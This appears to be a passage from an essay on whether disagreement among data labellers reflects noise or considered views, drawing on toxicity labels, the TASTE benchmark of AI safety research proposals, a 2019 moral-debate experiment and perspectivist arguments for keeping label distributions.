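On the toxicity data, the ideal classifier would match only 49% of primary "toxic" labels. For the other 51%, it would label a comment non-toxic even though the person who labeled it consistently considers it toxic.

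The estimates are rough because only the toxicity and adult-content datasets contained repeated labels. For the others, the researchers estimated flips from how well a statistical model could predict each rater's labels using those of similar raters. On adult content, where they could use both methods, the model-based method gave a flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated labels. The credibility figure of 62.6% may therefore count too much real disagreement as noise.

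They also tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, using that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed only about 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and accuracy measured on these most frequent answers.

Raters can give the same label consistently and still reject it on reflection. For example, someone who dislikes a dialect may call comments written in it toxic every time. Unstable labels are also hard to interpret. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a fact-checker who changes their answer may be focusing on a different part of the article and might accept either label. In Cailloux and Meinard's terms, both labels could be justifiable.

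Raters who deliberated over an item for an hour are likely to remember it. They may repeat their answer without reconsidering it, which makes the label look more stable than it is. A project could wait some weeks before asking them to label the item again, hide the earlier label and ask for fresh reasons. If the label has changed, the reasons might show whether the rater learned something or felt differently that day.

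### Hearing the other side

A project could test whether arguments overturn a label by showing each rater the best reason for the opposite label, then the best reply to that reason, and asking for a judgment after each. Leaving out the reply would bias the test, because raters can abandon a label over an objection that has a good answer. Researchers could count how many label changes were improvements in the MicroTalk experiments, but no one can do this for questions of value.

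In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran a partial version of this test with ten AI safety researchers while building a benchmark of whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher revised their own scores without having to agree with their partner.

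Researchers had 90 minutes to give first scores to 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus four minutes to discuss each one. Most people would want far more time before deciding whether to spend four months on a project.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 37% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or the text or the prompt was unclear. Pointing out the problem could settle these disagreements. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. Perhaps only an experiment could settle these disagreements.

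Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal as a simple first step, while their partner thought it lacked novelty. Each heard the other's argument and kept their first choice. Their disagreement seems likely to persist even after much longer reflection.

Discussion didn't make the two pairs agree more overall. Researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, and guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose only for judgments in which a researcher reported "strong" confidence, from 59% to 68%. These figures come from 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the rise could easily be chance.

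Averaging the confident researchers' original scores with their partners' gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion added something averaging didn't. But researchers could also change their confidence after talking, so the 68% may partly reflect that they chose better which judgments to call confident.

### What the 77% match in *TASTE* means

The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with one researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs so that a few proposals would not dominate the benchmark.

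The team checked the labels against scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different prompts, and often no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both, so the team took a score for each proposal separately, sometimes from different people. Leaving out ties, the labelled proposal scored higher 77% of the time over 85 pairs. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team dropped to meet the ten-pair limit.

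The figure applies to clear cases. We can infer little from it about how often researchers would agree on an ordinary pair of proposals, where the match after discussion was no better than chance. Sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way, and more once we account for the repeated use of the same 50 proposals.

An AI model could score higher than 77%, because that figure only measures how well some people's scores predict another person's preference. The best models scored 60% when the benchmark came out in August 2026. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that the labels and the comparison scores are equally accurate, with independent errors. If each were right about 87% of the time, they would agree 77% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77. A perfect judge would then agree with about 87% of the labels.

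If some pairs have no right answer, a model could also score above 77% by learning individual researchers' tastes. One researcher set about 40% of the labels. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, one model described that researcher as "a conservative scorer" and listed the kinds of proposal they tended to mark down. A model that learned these tastes well enough might score 85% without being any better at judging research.

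The benchmark could report results separately for the 16 pairs where most of the other researchers preferred the proposal that the label did not favor. A model that contradicts the label on one of these pairs gives the answer most of them preferred, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

### Private views after a moral debate

A group can agree on a label that its members don't privately accept. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports a large experiment on moral questions with audiences at two events. Participants gave private ratings before discussion, and those in Buenos Aires gave them again afterwards. The Buenos Aires analysis covered 3,288 people in groups of three.

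People first rated the acceptability of four actions from 0 to 10 and gave their confidence. Each group then had two minutes per action to agree on a rating. If it couldn't, it could write an "X", much like the "irresolvable" option in the labelling experiments. The organisers told people there was no advantage in reaching consensus. Finally, everyone rated the actions again in private.

Groups were more likely to agree when the member in the middle was confident and the others were less so. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's number. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3 but the middle view is 9, so the person at 0 would have to move much further to reach it than in a group that starts at 0, 1 and 10. Group averages moved towards an extreme in 41% of debates and towards the middle of the scale in 43%.

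Some of the compromise carried over into private views. Navajas and colleagues took the members with the lowest and highest first ratings in each group, and predicted each one's later rating from their own first rating and that of the member at the other extreme. In groups that reached consensus, the other member's rating had about a third of the combined weight. It had almost none in groups that failed to agree, or in artificial groups assembled from 98 students who had rated the actions twice without discussing them.

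Members at the ends changed their ratings 45.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 12.8% among the students. So people weren't merely going along with their group, though people open to persuasion may have been more likely both to reach consensus and to change their minds.

The table shows how widely ratings varied at each stage, measured by the standard deviation.

| Action | First private ratings | Group ratings | Later private ratings |
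|---|---|---|---|
| Adult siblings have consensual sex once | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother a baby to save their family from soldiers | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| A couple chooses an abortion at 20 weeks | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Researchers delete an AI program that asks them not to | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

After discussion, people's private ratings were more divided than before on three of the four actions, even though the group ratings suggested that opinion had narrowed. Group ratings are therefore a poor record of what people think after a discussion. The comparison doesn't prove that people rejected their group's rating, because the middle column leaves out groups that couldn't agree, and a compromise among three people naturally varies less than individual views.

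A project that wants to measure endorsement needs to distinguish accepting a label from agreeing with it. A rater who started at 0 might accept a 5 as a fair decision for the group and still privately believe that the action is a 1. That rater could answer yes to "Do you accept this label?" and no to "Is this your own view?" A company that needs a workable policy may care more about the first question, but only the second tests whether the label matches the rater's reflective conclusion.

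Timing matters too, because people who have just agreed to a label, like the Danish examiners, have a reason to defend it. It would be better to ask raters anonymously some days later, and to get their own labels before showing them the group's.

A further check is to show some raters a label and reasons from another group that reached the opposite conclusion, without saying which group they came from. If raters endorse whichever label they see, their endorsement of the real label is weak evidence for that label. In *Aligning to Illusions*, some raters failed to notice that researchers had swapped their preferences, and those raters might well have endorsed either one.

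### Keeping the distribution or choosing one label

If people would still disagree after reflection, a single label leaves out something true about the item. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned whether crowdsourced labels have one underlying truth, and many researchers now want datasets to keep every rater's label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) criticises the assumption that disagreement comes from biased or inept raters and should therefore be removed as noise. Supporters also note that a consensus label tends to lose minority opinions, and that an item can have several reasonable labels.

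Keeping the individual labels also preserves information that may affect a decision. Suppose 30% of users would find one chatbot reply unacceptable and 10% would find another unacceptable. Majority voting labels both "acceptable". But suppose the company thinks that showing a reply to someone who finds it unacceptable is three times as bad as withholding it from someone who doesn't. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from showing the first reply and 0.7 from withholding it, so the company should withhold it. For the second reply, the expected harm is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from showing it and 0.9 from withholding it, so the company should show it.

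The usual reply is that someone eventually has to make a decision. Gordon and colleagues cite YouTube deciding whether a video can earn advertising money and a website deciding whether to remove a comment. Even if a model predicts the split of opinion perfectly, the platform must choose one action, and many people may object to it. A company with a content policy may also prefer prescriptive guidelines, which settle such questions before labelling starts.

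This is a good argument for making one decision, but not for deleting the labels behind it. A project can train a model to predict the distribution of labels and apply a separate rule to choose the action. The people who set the rule can then change it without collecting the labels again, and users who object can see whether the problem lies in the rule or in the labels.

The raw distribution of labels includes slips and careless answers as well as considered opinions. If 40% of raters call a reply unacceptable because they misread it, keeping their labels leaves a mistake in the data. Some newer statistical models therefore estimate each rater's competence while allowing different groups to have different correct labels. If the raters differ from the people who will use the system, even their considered opinions may not be split in the same proportions as the users' opinions.

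A project that collects deliberated labels could separately store each rater's first-pass label, their reasons, their private label after discussion and the group's decision. Users of the dataset could then see whether a 60–40 split remained after discussion. If the dataset holds only the final label, they can't distinguish a view that everyone came to share from one that 40% of the raters still reject.
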